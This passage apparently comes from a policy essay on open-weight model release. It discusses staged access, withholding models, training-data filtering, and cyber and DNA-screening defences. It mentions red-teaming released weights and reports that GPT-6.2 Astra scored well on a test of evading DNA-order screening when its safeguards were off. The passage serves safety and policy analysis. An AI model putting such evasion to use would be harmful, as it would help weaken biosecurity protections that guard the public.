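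Kimi K3 went through a short version of this process. Its developer planned to publish the weights eleven days after launching the model as a service, which was long enough for a preliminary government assessment but probably too short for a thorough one.

During staged access, the developer or a trusted outside team has to attack the weights to learn how modified versions would behave. Customers' use of a hosted model reveals little about this, because they can't fine-tune the weights unless the developer lets them. The developer should also decide in advance which results would stop the release, since otherwise the final stage may become a formality. Giving the weights to researchers carries a risk too, because one leaked copy is enough to make the release permanent.

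A developer can also withhold its most capable model and publish a smaller or older one. Many users would still get a model they can run privately and study in detail. If the developer first offered a model as a monitored service for a year, defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could run it without restrictions. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is another compromise, though it is not yet known whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills without also weakening defensive ones.

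Withholding weights also hurts defenders, because a security team in Hugging Face's position would have to use a weaker private model or depend on a closed provider. The delay also helps less if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Withholding therefore makes the most sense for a model well ahead of other open-weight models, but the developer also has the most to gain commercially from releasing such a model.

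The remaining option is to make attacks less likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in technologies that protect society against biological and cyber threats, alongside better ways to stop people from fine-tuning models for harm. Stronger defences help whether an attacker uses a closed model or an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

AI is already helping cyber defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a published fix protects only those who install it. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature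 enough to rely on.

Biology has fewer defences that can be updated so quickly. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer's model refuses requests. This screening also needs to improve, given how well GPT-6.2 Astra did on SecureBio's test of evading it when the model's biological safeguards were off. A developer that relies on such defences when releasing a model's weights should check whether they are in use yet and how well they work against the modified model.
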